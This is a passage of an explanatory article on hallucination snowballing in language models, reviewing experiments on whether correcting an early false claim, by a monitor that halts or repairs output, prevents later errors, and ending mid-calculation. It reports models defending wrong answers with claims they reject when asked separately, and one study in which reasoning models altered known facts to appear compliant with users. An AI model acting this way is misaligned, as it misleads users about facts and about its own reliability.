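# Early Correction of False Claims as a Remedy for Hallucination Snowballing in Language Models

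## What hallucination snowballing is and what early correction is meant to do

In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Hallucination snowballing occurs when a false claim early in an answer causes the model to make further false claims that it would not otherwise have made. Zhang, Press and colleagues named the pattern in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Early correction is a proposed remedy in which a monitor checks the answer as the model writes it. At the first false claim, the monitor either stops the answer or repairs the claim, to prevent the errors that would have followed.

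Early correction assumes that the first false claim causes the later ones, so removing it in time should prevent them. If the later ones have another cause, the monitor fixes one claim and the rest of the answer will be about as bad as before. Without correction, both cases produce an answer with several false claims, so telling them apart takes some care with definitions.

### How an answer depends on its own beginning

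A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At step i, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), based on all the preceding text, and a sampling rule picks one. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text. The preceding text at each step is called the prefix. It contains the user's question and everything the model has already written in its answer, true or false.

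Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, call token-by-token sampling irrevocable because the model cannot revise a token once it is drawn. Suppose a biography needs a birthplace, and the model gives the right town a probability of 60 percent and a wrong town 30 percent. In about three answers out of ten, sampling will draw the wrong town, and every later step will have that town in its input. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, bases a theory of hallucination on this moment, when a spread of possibilities collapses into one fixed error that is carried into every later step. The model can still write "in fact, she came from elsewhere" a sentence later, but the wrong town stays in the text.

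During training, a model learns to predict each token of an existing text from the real tokens before it, but when generating text it predicts from its own output. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch, known as exposure bias, causes snowballing, because training rewards continuations that fit the prefix, and the prefixes in training do not contain the model's own mistakes.

A simpler argument about accumulating errors is often called snowballing too, but it proves less. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. If a model picks a wrong token with probability ε at each step, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains no wrong token is about (1 − ε)^L. With ε at 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one wrong token is just over 0.86. But the formula uses only the error rate after a correct prefix, while snowballing depends on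 the error rate after a false one. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a program wrapped around the model could check for an error, backtrack and try something else, which is roughly what early correction does. This requires the model to predict well when its prefix is correct.

A false claim in the prefix also doesn't force the model to follow it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, distinguishes three possible outcomes when a step is altered. The text may reach the right result without acknowledging the error, correct the error openly, or carry it forward.

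### Three kinds of later false claim

Here is an invented biography of an invented composer:

"Ilse Varga was a composer born in Graz. The register of Graz Cathedral records her baptism. She was a native of Styria and went to school in Graz. Her second string quartet won a state prize in 1962. She died in 2004."

Suppose that Varga was born in Pécs, in southern Hungary, and went to school there, that no Graz register mentions her, and that she never won a state prize. The date of death is correct. The birthplace is then the first error, meaning the earliest false claim in the answer. The four false claims that come after it are called downstream errors, whether or not the first error caused them.

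The model defends its first error by citing the baptismal record as evidence for the wrong birthplace. It elaborates on the error with the claims about Styria (the Austrian state whose capital is Graz) and school, which depend on that birthplace and add details that fit it. The claim about the state prize is unrelated to the error, because it would be just as false, and just as easy to write, in a biography that began with Pécs.

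Early correction might prevent the claims that defend or elaborate on the birthplace, but it has no obvious way to prevent the unrelated one. A study that counts all downstream errors together will therefore understate how much correction reduces errors in the claims that depend on the birthplace. Counting only those claims will overstate how much correction improves the answer as a whole.

### Three explanations for errors that occur together

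Sorting claims by their content does not show why the model wrote them. The false birthplace may have led to the sentence about school in Graz, or the model may have lacked information about Varga's schooling and would have made something up anyway.

On the commitment explanation, the model has the relevant facts but keeps its text consistent with what it has already written. After giving Graz as the birthplace, it produces a baptismal record there that it would reject if asked about it alone. An isolated check tests for this by putting one claim to the model in a new session without its earlier answer. Passing the check doesn't show that the model recognized the error while writing. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) distinguishes the knowledge a model shows when asked separately from its momentary belief, meaning whether its internal state while writing marks the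 answer as correct. A model can fail to use a fact that it would produce on request, so "knowing better" in this literature usually means only that the model passes the isolated check. If commitment is the cause, correcting the birthplace should let the model use what it knows, and the claims that depended on Graz should become true or disappear.

On the knowledge-gap explanation, the model lacks the facts about Varga and guesses each time it needs one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why to expect such guesses. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Guessing is also the better strategy on the usual tests, which give no points for "I don't know". They show that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get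 at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. They also warn against blaming hallucinations on badly chosen prefixes, because their analysis does not depend on the model writing word by word. If a knowledge gap causes the errors throughout the biography, the model will make about as many later errors after its birthplace claim is corrected, but they will be different ones, such as an invented school in Pécs.

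The third explanation is that some later claims simply follow from the first error, which requires neither hidden knowledge nor a general gap. Anyone born in Graz is a native of Styria, so the inference is valid and only its premise is false. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a step an accumulation error, as opposed to a native error, which contains a mistake of its own. *MM-Snowball* (2026), which covers conversations about images, uses the term "derived hallucinations" for claims that are logical given a false premise but have no basis in fact. Correcting the first error should repair these claims almost mechanically, because the same inference gives a true conclusion when the birthplace is corrected to Pécs.

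The explanations come apart more clearly when an experimenter also tries a second wrong town, say Linz, in place of the true one.

| Explanation | After inserting Pécs (true) | After inserting Linz (also false) | Isolated check of a later false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Dependent claims turn true or vanish | New false claims that fit Linz | Model rejects the claim |
| Knowledge gap | About as many false claims, now set in Pécs | About as many false claims, now set in Linz | Model accepts the claim or cannot tell |
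| Logical consequence | False consequences vanish | New false consequences of Linz | Depends on whether the model knows the birthplace |

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) states two of these predictions as tests of the view that a model knew the truth but was trapped by an early commitment. If that view is right, a true replacement should beat a false one, and the model should answer correctly in isolation. The benefit of a true replacement cannot distinguish commitment from logical consequence, since both predict it, so one has to examine the later claim. "A native of Styria" is true if the stated birthplace is true, but the baptismal record does not follow from the birthplace, so it is a new falsehood even on the model's own premises. A single answer can contain errors of every kind, in which case a repair will remove some and leave others.

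### Halting, silent replacement and announced correction

Halting ends the answer at the flagged claim. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a detector that labels tokens as the model produces them, so that a system can abstain when the risk looks high. Halting needs only a detector, not a source for the right answer. Because no text follows the flagged claim, halting prevents every later error, including the unrelated prize, whichever explanation is true. For the same reason, it provides no evidence that the first error caused any others, and the reader never gets the correct date of death.

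In silent replacement, the system edits the prefix and lets the model continue as if the error had never happened. It changes Graz to Pécs, for example, without marking the change. This gives the cleanest experiment because the two prefixes differ in only one claim, but the system must get the true birthplace from somewhere. Deleting the claim avoids the need to know the true birthplace, but the model may write the same claim again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures this as resilience, the number of times one must intervene before the content of a removed sentence stops coming back. Silent edits are also a problem in chatbots that show text as they write it, because the reader may already have seen the word Graz.

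Announced correction leaves the error in place and adds a statement that it was wrong, as in "Graz-born composer. Correction: her birthplace was Pécs." This statement can come from outside the model. *SecReason* (2026), a system for computer code, scans the drafts a model writes while reasoning and inserts a warning into the text when it finds a security flaw, and the model then repairs the draft. The model can also announce the error itself. Yang and Jia use "retraction" for a model's immediate, unprompted acknowledgement that its answer was wrong, whether or not a right answer follows. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, then a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", then the right solution.

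An announced correction leaves both towns in the prefix, along with a remark about which one to trust, so the later text could in principle draw on either. Evidence that silent replacement prevents later errors is therefore weak evidence that an announced correction will.

### What a downstream effect is

The quantity of interest is a difference between two continuations. Take an answer up to and including its flagged claim. Let the model continue from the unchanged prefix and count the false claims that come after the flagged one; call the average count N₀. Then make the intervention, let the model continue from the changed prefix, and call the average count N₁. The downstream effect is

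N₀ − N₁.

A positive value means the intervention prevented false claims. Neither count includes the flagged claim, because the intervention corrects or removes it by design. Including it would credit every method with one prevented error per answer, even a method that changed nothing after that claim. In the biography, N₀ is 4. If the continuation from Pécs contains only the false prize, N₁ is 1 and the effect is 3.

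Both counts are averages because sampling gives a different continuation each time, so a single pair of texts may differ by chance. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures how much individual sentences in a chain of reasoning matter, draws 100 continuations with a given sentence and 100 without it. Both sets must also start from the same question and the same point in the answer. Comparing answers that contain an early error with answers that don't would be misleading, because hard topics produce both early and late errors.

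A repaired answer that is shorter has fewer places for a false claim, so a fair comparison reports the number of words or claims in each continuation, or the share of later claims that are false. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, treat the growing length of an answer as a cause of later errors, separate from mistakes in the prefix. If the model declines to continue from an edited prefix, it writes no false claims, and Sadi and colleagues count such a response as missing instead of error-free. A comparison also needs a rule for whether repeating an earlier error, such as "back in Graz" in the last paragraph, counts as a new error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set for reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a step that merely restates an earlier mistake and marks as wrong a step that uses the mistake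 to support or advance a conclusion. Other rules would be defensible, provided that the same one applies to both continuations.

An overall accuracy score does not measure any of this. Long answers are usually scored by precision, which Amit and colleagues define as the number of correct units divided by the number of units the model produced. Varga's biography makes six claims, counting Styria and school separately, and one is true, so its precision is 1/6. If an editor corrects the birthplace after the model has finished, precision doubles to 2/6, but the four later false claims remain. One method in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) splits a finished answer into single claims, estimates the probability that the source documents support each one, and deletes those below 0.50. If it judged every claim correctly, only the date of death would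 remain in Varga's biography, and precision would be 1.

That text may well be better for a reader. But the program had to find all five false claims one by one, and it prevented none of them. Early correction is meant to prevent further false claims by catching one. Testing whether it does requires comparing what the model writes next with and without the correction.

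## The first experiments: false answers defended by claims the model can reject

The term "hallucination snowballing" comes from experiments on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 that Zhang and colleagues released as a preprint in spring 2023. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 added an open model, LLaMA2-70B-chat. All three models are now old, but other groups have reused the questions, and the debate over early correction still relies on the result.

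The experiments were designed to catch a model defending a wrong answer with claims it would reject if asked about them separately. This was expected when the model states its answer before explaining it, as people usually do with yes/no questions, and the answer takes more computation than the model can perform while choosing one token. The second condition is based on a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of network behind these models. If certain standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, a transformer cannot solve large, inherently sequential problems in a single generation step. A model that answers such a question with its first word will sometimes be wrong, and it then has to explain a wrong answer.

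### Three sets of questions and a second session

Each of the three sets contains 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first set ask whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the right answer is always yes. Questions in the second ask whether any US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and the right answer is always no. Each question in the third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 lettered cities and asks whether some series of flights leads from one city to another, and the right answer is again always no. The theorem applies to the prime and flight questions. The senator questions are presumably hard to answer in one word for a different reason, since the model has to search its memory for a person who meets both conditions.

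The right answers are fixed in advance so that a model that answers wrongly must back its answer with a specific, easily checked claim, namely a factorization, a senator's name or a flight.

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered that it was not and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. In the isolated check, held in a separate session, GPT-4 said that 13 does not divide 9677. A false claim counted as snowballed only if the model rejected it in this check. For the primes, ChatGPT extracted the proposed factors from each wrong answer, and the original model was then asked about each factor. For the senators, the model was asked whether the named person had represented the state and attended the college. For the flights, it was asked whether the flight existed and connected with the next one.

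GPT-4 did not reject all of its false claims when asked about them in a new session. It once supported a wrong answer by naming Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, as a graduate of Dartmouth College. He never attended Dartmouth, but GPT-4 repeated the claim in the new session and added a graduation year. This looks like a knowledge gap, and the authors did not count it as hallucination snowballing.

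GPT-4 began 95.67 percent of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98.40 percent. GPT-4's accuracy was 16.6 percent and ChatGPT's was 39.87 percent, and both models went on to justify every wrong answer. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 500 and how many of those were supported by a claim the model later rejected.

| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 339 wrong, 125 rejected | 153 wrong, 98 rejected | 410 wrong, 396 rejected |
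| GPT-4 | 374 wrong, 346 rejected | 435 wrong, 323 rejected | 442 wrong, 417 rejected |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 248 wrong, 215 rejected | 265 wrong, 257 rejected | 487 wrong, 474 rejected |

Averaged over the three sets, the models rejected 67, 87 and 94 percent of their own supporting claims. ChatGPT rejected nearly all of its invented flights but just over a third of its false factorizations, so commitment to its initial answer poorly explains most of its errors on primes.

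Because OpenAI kept updating its models, both sessions were rerun in March 2024. Error rates averaged 88.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 75.9 percent for GPT-4, and both models rejected over 90 percent of their supporting claims.

### The comparison that is missing

Zhang and colleagues compared what a model wrote after a wrong first word with what it said in another session, not with what it would have written after the right first word. In terms of the downstream effect defined earlier, they observed errors of the type that N₀ counts but did not measure N₁. The study therefore shows that a model can write a false claim that it is able to reject, but not that correcting the first word would have prevented the claim. Their conclusion that early mistakes lead to mistakes "that otherwise would not be made" reads as if the study had shown this too.

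The missing trial would start the answer about 9677 with "Yes" and let GPT-4 continue. Correction would almost certainly do well there, because an answer that begins "Yes, 9677 is prime" needs no factorization. But that advantage comes from the design of the questions, in which only a wrong answer needs a specific supporting claim. A monitor would also have to know whether 9677 is prime, which is the question GPT-4 was asked. In a biography, most later sentences don't depend on a single word in this way, so the experiments that replace a first false claim in running text are a harder test.

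Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested part of the idea causally by changing the model's internal state instead of its first word. They used five small instruction-tuned models and four sets of two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They found a direction in the model's activations, just before it began to reason, that separated questions it would answer "yes" from questions it would answer "no". They then pushed the activations toward the wrong answer on questions the model had got right.

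The push often flipped the answer, and for most combinations of model and task it did so far more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Some explanations then contained invented premises that supported the new answer. One model, pushed toward "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player. The model had answered these questions correctly without the push, so the push plausibly caused such falsehoods. In other cases the premises stayed true but the wrong conclusion did not follow from them, so a wrong commitment does not always produce false support. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every step, including the final answer, so they cannot tell how much of its effect came through the explanation.

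### One right answer per set, and an easier second question

Because each set has a single right answer, a model that leans toward the other answer will appear to fail at the task. Only about one number in nine between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, so "No" is a sensible default for a model that cannot work the problem out in one step. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested for this by reusing the 500 primes and adding 500 composite numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 labelled about 99 percent of the mixed set composite, and its accuracy was 51.1 percent, about the same as chance. Its responses averaged 3.9 characters, so it was giving the wrong "No" without any explanation to defend it.

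Such a model would get almost everything wrong on primes alone, and in the 2024 rerun by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 was wrong on 494 of 500 primes. Their original tests used the earlier version, which did somewhat better on the mixed set (59.6 percent when asked for only a yes or no). The 16.6 percent accuracy is thus a poor measure of how well GPT-4 could reason about these questions.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, give another reason to suspect that models lean toward one answer. They put the same 1,500 questions to 14 models, up to Llama 3, and told them to answer yes or no first. GPT-4 was wrong on 86 percent and Llama-3-70B on 87 percent, but the much weaker RedPajama 3B was wrong on only 39 percent. That order would be strange if the questions measured ability. The study scored only the yes or no and ran no isolated check, so it replicates the wrong answers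 but not the snowballing.

A bias toward one answer explains the first error but not why the model then writes 13 × 745. It could, however, distort the isolated check on primes. The wrong first answer and the right reply to the check ("No, 13 is not a factor") are both "No", so a model that says "No" to every question about large numbers would pass. In the senator and flight sets, the wrong answer is "Yes" and the right reply about the false claim is "No", so a preference for one word can't produce both results. GPT-4 still rejected 74 percent of its false claims about senators and 94 percent of its invented flights.

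Checking the claim separately is also easier than answering the original question. Proving by hand that 9677 is prime takes trial division by the 25 primes up to 97, while refuting GPT-4's factorization takes one division. The flight check is easier still, since the prompt repeats the list of flights and the model only has to look one up. GPT-4 can therefore fail the question and pass the check without any hidden knowledge of the answer. This does not undo the finding, because snowballing concerns the supporting claim, which the model could refute. But the paper does not report how often the models accept true factors or true flights, which would show how far they are telling false claims from true ones rather than rejecting claims out of habit.

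In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander and colleagues took 500 cases in which models named the wrong college for a senator and searched public collections of training text. For the Llama models, the correct college was commonly there. These models had probably been trained on the correct answer, which fits the commitment explanation better than missing data does, though a model can be trained on a fact without retaining it.

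### Changing how the model picks its words

More random sampling, which might let a model avoid a wrong first word, barely reduced GPT-4's errors. Zhang and colleagues had used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. When they raised the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4 percent to 82.5 percent at 0.6 and 81.7 percent at 0.9. Its rate of rejecting its own claims stayed at about 85 percent or higher. They also argued, without testing it, that restricting sampling to the most probable tokens could only strengthen the tendency to commit to an answer immediately.

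Beam search comes closer to early correction. The program keeps several candidate texts alive and can drop one that began badly if another turns out more probable overall. The ICML version tried it on LLaMA2-70B-chat with ten candidates. Errors on primes fell from 49.6 to 35.2 percent, errors on senators rose from 53 to 73 percent, and the average did not change. Since the right answer is yes for primes and no for senators, both movements amount to the model saying "Yes" more often. That looks more like a shifted lean than like better answers. (The paper's counts for the flight set disagree, with 459 wrong answers in one place and 495 in another, but neither figure would make beam search an improvement overall.)

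### Reasoning first, or prevention by delay

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question had a far larger effect. Over all 1,500 questions, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 and ChatGPT's from 902 to 141. Both models answered every senator question correctly. LLaMA2-70B-chat did not improve, with 1,000 wrong answers before and 1,003 after.

The false supporting claims mostly disappeared because the instruction prevented the wrong answer, so this result is not a success of early correction. With the plain question, GPT-4 chooses "Yes" or "No" before writing any divisions. With the instruction, it writes the divisions first and chooses the answer with their results already in its prefix, so it never writes the false "No" and there is nothing for a monitor to flag.

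The cases where the delay failed are more relevant to early correction. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 (95 percent) still rested on a claim that it rejected in isolation, compared with 87 percent before. In one answer about flights, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when only two did, then used the nonexistent flight to city C in the next step. The instruction made first errors rarer, but the model remained about as likely to build on the ones it made.

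For the ICML version the authors also made the questions harder by combining three in one, for example asking which of three states had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. With the step-by-step instruction in place, ChatGPT was wrong on 60.2 percent of these and GPT-4 on 56.9 percent. On inspecting the outputs, the authors found the old habit of answering before reasoning. The instruction only helps if the model follows it. (The sample question about primes includes 2171, which is 13 × 167, so a few of the labels may be wrong.)

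Later work supports the importance of reasoning before answering, though a wrong first word does not always lead to a wrong explanation. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before reasoning, but for the number 17077 it then reasoned correctly that the number is prime, contradicting its first word. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a study of a single puzzle, found that a prompt for structured reasoning lost its benefit once the required format put the conclusion first.

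Diffusion language models allow a cleaner test because they fill in positions across the whole text instead of writing from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that these models stay accurate when the answer is placed before the reasoning, while ordinary models become significantly less accurate. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that diffusion models do lose accuracy when the answer is fixed too early. Holding back the answer slot improved accuracy on all three models tested, compared with holding back a matching stretch of the reasoning. Together, the two results suggest that when the answer is fixed matters more than where it appears. However, marking out an answer slot in the second experiment itself caused the models to fix their answers earlier than they otherwise would.

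Delaying the answer until after the reasoning can also hurt accuracy. In an image task described in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model had to choose among statements. Asking it to answer before justifying its choice changed 39 of 500 predictions, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight. The suggested reason is that the model's own reasoning about a wrong option influenced its choice. A false claim in reasoning written before the answer can do the same damage as a false first word, because that reasoning is also part of the prefix.

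Reasoning first may not always postpone the decision, either. Cox and colleagues could often read the eventual answer from the model's activations before any reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation, scores ran from 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the four tasks, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut the model's reasoning at nine points on puzzles with several valid solutions and sampled 16 continuations from each point. The final solution settled gradually, with a jump when the model first tried out an assignment. Delaying the answer seems to work best on problems the model has to work out, which would explain why it helped so much on primes and flights.

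### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out long reasoning by default, which removes the first of the two conditions for snowballing. No published study appears to have tested such a model on the three question sets with the isolated check. The original researchers did the most recent complete run in March 2024. A model that works through the divisions unprompted would probably give few wrong answers to examine, as GPT-4 did when told to think step by step.

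Related work suggests that the same pattern now occurs within models' reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) follows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it tries to recall when a researcher received an honor. The model begins with "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details and ends up fairly sure of the wrong year. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2 percent of the way through at high effort. Because high-effort reasoning is longer, the wrong answer did not necessarily appear after less text. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes models that repeat one false sentence throughout their reasoning. It also describes the opposite case, in which a model abandons the answer its reasoning had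 reached and gives a different one.

These studies lack the isolated check, so they cannot show whether a model's false claims come from commitment to an earlier answer or from ignorance. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) comes closer, because its reasoning models demonstrably had the facts they misstated. When no true answer could satisfy the instructions, the models altered facts to appear compliant. However, they were staying consistent with the user's demand rather than with an error of their own.

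### Training a model to take its answer back

Zhang and colleagues thought prompts and sampling methods would not be enough. They suggested that models rarely take back a claim because published text rarely shows anyone doing so, since writers revise their drafts and readers see only the finished version. They therefore proposed training models on corrected mistakes, and the ICML version also suggests marking retractions with special tokens. GPT-4 already took back its own answer in a few cases.

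Yang and Jia have since run something close to this experiment. They asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when answering separate questions, a filter much like the isolated check. They then let the model continue and counted how often it retracted the answer. Of the three models, Llama3.1-8B did best, retracting 26 percent of these answers on one set of questions and 15 percent on the other. The lowest rate was 1.5 percent.

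They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on answers followed by a statement of whether the answer was correct. The retraction rates on the two question sets rose to 85 and 90 percent. On the politician questions and others like them, the share of retractions that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent, so more than one in five retractions now withdrew a correct answer. On the other set, which asks for the child of a named parent, that share rose from 77 to 90 percent.

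This is good evidence that training can teach a model to flag errors it has the knowledge to catch. But the test questions resembled the training questions, and the trained response ends with the verdict. Yang and Jia did not measure whether a longer answer contains fewer false claims after a retraction, which is the part of the proposal that concerns early correction.

A model that can backtrack may still return to the wrong place. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a truthful and a hallucinated response to the same question from R1-7B, a small model trained to reason at length. In the hallucinated response, late steps drew on earlier flawed steps, and the model's attempt to backtrack led it to a wrong answer.

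## Whether false claims cluster after the first one

Zhang and colleagues chose questions on which a wrong first word made a false justification almost unavoidable. Ordinary long answers don't have this constraint, so other researchers have checked them claim by claim to see whether false claims cluster. If a claim is no more likely to be false after an error than after a true claim, fixing the first error cannot prevent many later ones. If it is more likely to be false, the first error may be the cause, or both errors may come from the same gap in the model's knowledge.

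### Error rates along an answer

Chakrabarti's July 2026 preprint covers 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All ran without a separate reasoning phase. They answered prompts from three benchmarks: biographies of 64 people (FActScore), questions on 401 topics (LongFact++), and 48 entities taken from real conversations with chatbots (WildHallucinations). The model Claude split each answer into claims and looked for evidence for each one, searching the web for the first two benchmarks and a fixed set of web pages for the third. The preprint counts a claim as false if Claude found no support for it, and nobody checked Claude's labels by hand.

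Chakrabarti then estimated how the error rate changes with a claim's relative position in the answer. Each answer had its own baseline, so an answer about an obscure person could start at a higher error rate than one about a celebrity. The rate rose significantly over the answer in 20 of 22 model-benchmark combinations on FActScore and LongFact++, and in 10 of 11 on WildHallucinations. On LongFact++, the estimated rate rose from 11 percent at the start to about 28 percent at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63 to about 72 percent for Qwen3-0.6B.

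The preprint's main claim, that bigger models snowball faster, depends on expressing these rises as proportions of the starting rate. By that measure, the 32B model's rate rose 153 percent and the 0.6B model's rose 14 percent. In percentage points the rises are 17 and 9, and the largest in the Qwen3 family is the 4B model's, at 23. A high starting rate also leaves a model little room to get worse. Qwen3-1.7B started at 90 percent on biographies, so its rate could have risen by at most 11 percent of that. The OLMo models showed the opposite pattern on biographies, with a smaller proportional rise at 32B than at 7B.

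A model's error rate may rise during a response because it runs out of facts it knows well, rather than because earlier errors cause later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using GPT-4o biographies of 183 people. Precision, the share of stated facts that were supported, fell from 94.5 percent when they asked for 100 words to 90.5 percent at around 500. They then had the model write about a person's early life or personal life at various lengths, followed by 200 words on the person's career. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5 percent regardless of the length of the preceding text. But when they asked for 400 words on one part of a life, instead of 200 words on each of two parts, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points lower.

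Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts, which correcting an early error would not change. The flat career score is also some evidence against errors spreading between sections of a biography, since a longer opening section probably contained more false claims. It is weaker evidence about whether errors spread within a section.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in false claims toward the end of answers on WildHallucinations, one of the benchmarks where Chakrabarti did find an increase. The 2026 paper's plot covers answers of up to 12 claims.

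### An older dispute: do errors accumulate?

Researchers disagreed about whether errors accumulate well before they studied factual claims in chatbot answers. They argued over exposure bias, the mismatch between a model's training on real text and its writing from its own output. Two groups tested it on the same collection of Wikipedia articles and reached opposite conclusions.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed their analysis from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per step when it predicts from real text, and R its total error over T steps when it predicts from its own. Then

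Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε.

At the lower limit, errors add up without causing further errors. At the upper limit, each step is worse than the one before, and the total error grows with the square of the length of the output.

To see where a real model falls, they gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from the Wikipedia articles and let it write until the text reached up to 512 tokens. The "expert" was another GPT-2, fine-tuned on these articles, and the error at each step was the distance between the two models' next-word probabilities. Total error grew nearly with the square of the length. Ordinary sampling produced 39 percent more error than the lower limit, and greedy decoding 61 percent more (a figure caption in the same paper gives over 70 percent). Some greedy outputs failed badly. After a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War, for example, GPT-2 repeatedly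 wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained two language models and had each continue prefixes of real text, of its own text, and of real text with the words shuffled. If errors accumulate, a model should write worse after its own text than after real text, and the gap should grow with the length of the prefix. The gap was about 1 percent on automatic quality scores and did not grow between 20 and 60 tokens. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave 3.74 to continuations of real 20-token prefixes and 3.72 to continuations of the model's own.

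Shuffled prefixes did more damage, lowering one quality score by 6 to 10 percent. The damage faded when the model generated some text before scoring began, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery.

The two studies may disagree partly because they examined different lengths of text. He and colleagues scored only the 20 tokens after each prefix and tried prefixes of up to about 100 tokens, while Arora and colleagues followed the text to 512 tokens. The later study also used another GPT-2 as its reference model, whose probabilities are an unreliable guide to how a good writer would continue strange text, such as a passage that has started to loop.

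Neither study measured whether the generated text was true. In one sample from the earlier study, the model continues a scrambled passage about the air force officer Frank Headlam by writing that a wing commander replaced him in October 1942. This continuation counts as recovery because it reads like an encyclopaedia, whether or not the event took place. A model could fully recover its fluency and still base further claims on a false one, such as a wrong birthplace. Testing for snowballing therefore requires labelling individual claims as true or false.

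### Relative risk

With such labels, one can compare claims that follow a false claim with claims that follow a true one. The relative risk is the ratio of the two error rates:

relative risk = P(false | previous claim false) / P(false | previous claim true).

A ratio of 1 means that a claim is no more or less likely to be false when the previous one is false. Chakrabarti calculated the ratio for four Qwen3 models on LongFact++, both over all answers and over only "mixed" answers, which contain at least one true and one false claim. There were 6,450 to 8,064 pairs of neighbouring claims per model, of which 2,416 to 5,361 came from mixed answers.

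| Model | All: error rate after a true claim | All: after a false claim | All: relative risk | Mixed: after a true claim | Mixed: after a false claim | Mixed: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.93 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.85 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 |

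Every 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio excludes 1, so false claims cluster in these answers. The ratio rises with model size in both samples because larger models make fewer errors after true claims, which shrinks the denominator. From 1.7B upward, the difference between the two error rates stays at 0.40 to 0.42 across all answers and 0.20 to 0.21 across mixed ones.

The rise in relative risk with model size also depends on the decoding method. The table uses unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. When Chakrabarti repeated the measurement with greedy decoding on a subset of 32 prompts, the relative risk in mixed answers was 1.43 at 0.6B, 2.14 at 4B, 1.66 at 8B and 1.79 at 14B. False claims still clustered at every size, but the ratio no longer rose steadily. These figures are noisy because the subset is small. The preprint gives no relative risk for any model above 14B, so extending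 the trend to today's largest systems would be a guess.

### How hard topics imitate snowballing

Clustering can arise with no influence between claims at all. Suppose a model writes ten-claim answers, half on familiar topics and half on obscure ones. On a familiar topic each claim is false with probability 0.1, and on an obscure one with probability 0.7, whatever came before. Pooling the answers gives

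P(false | previous false) = (0.1² + 0.7²) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.625

P(false | previous true) = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25.

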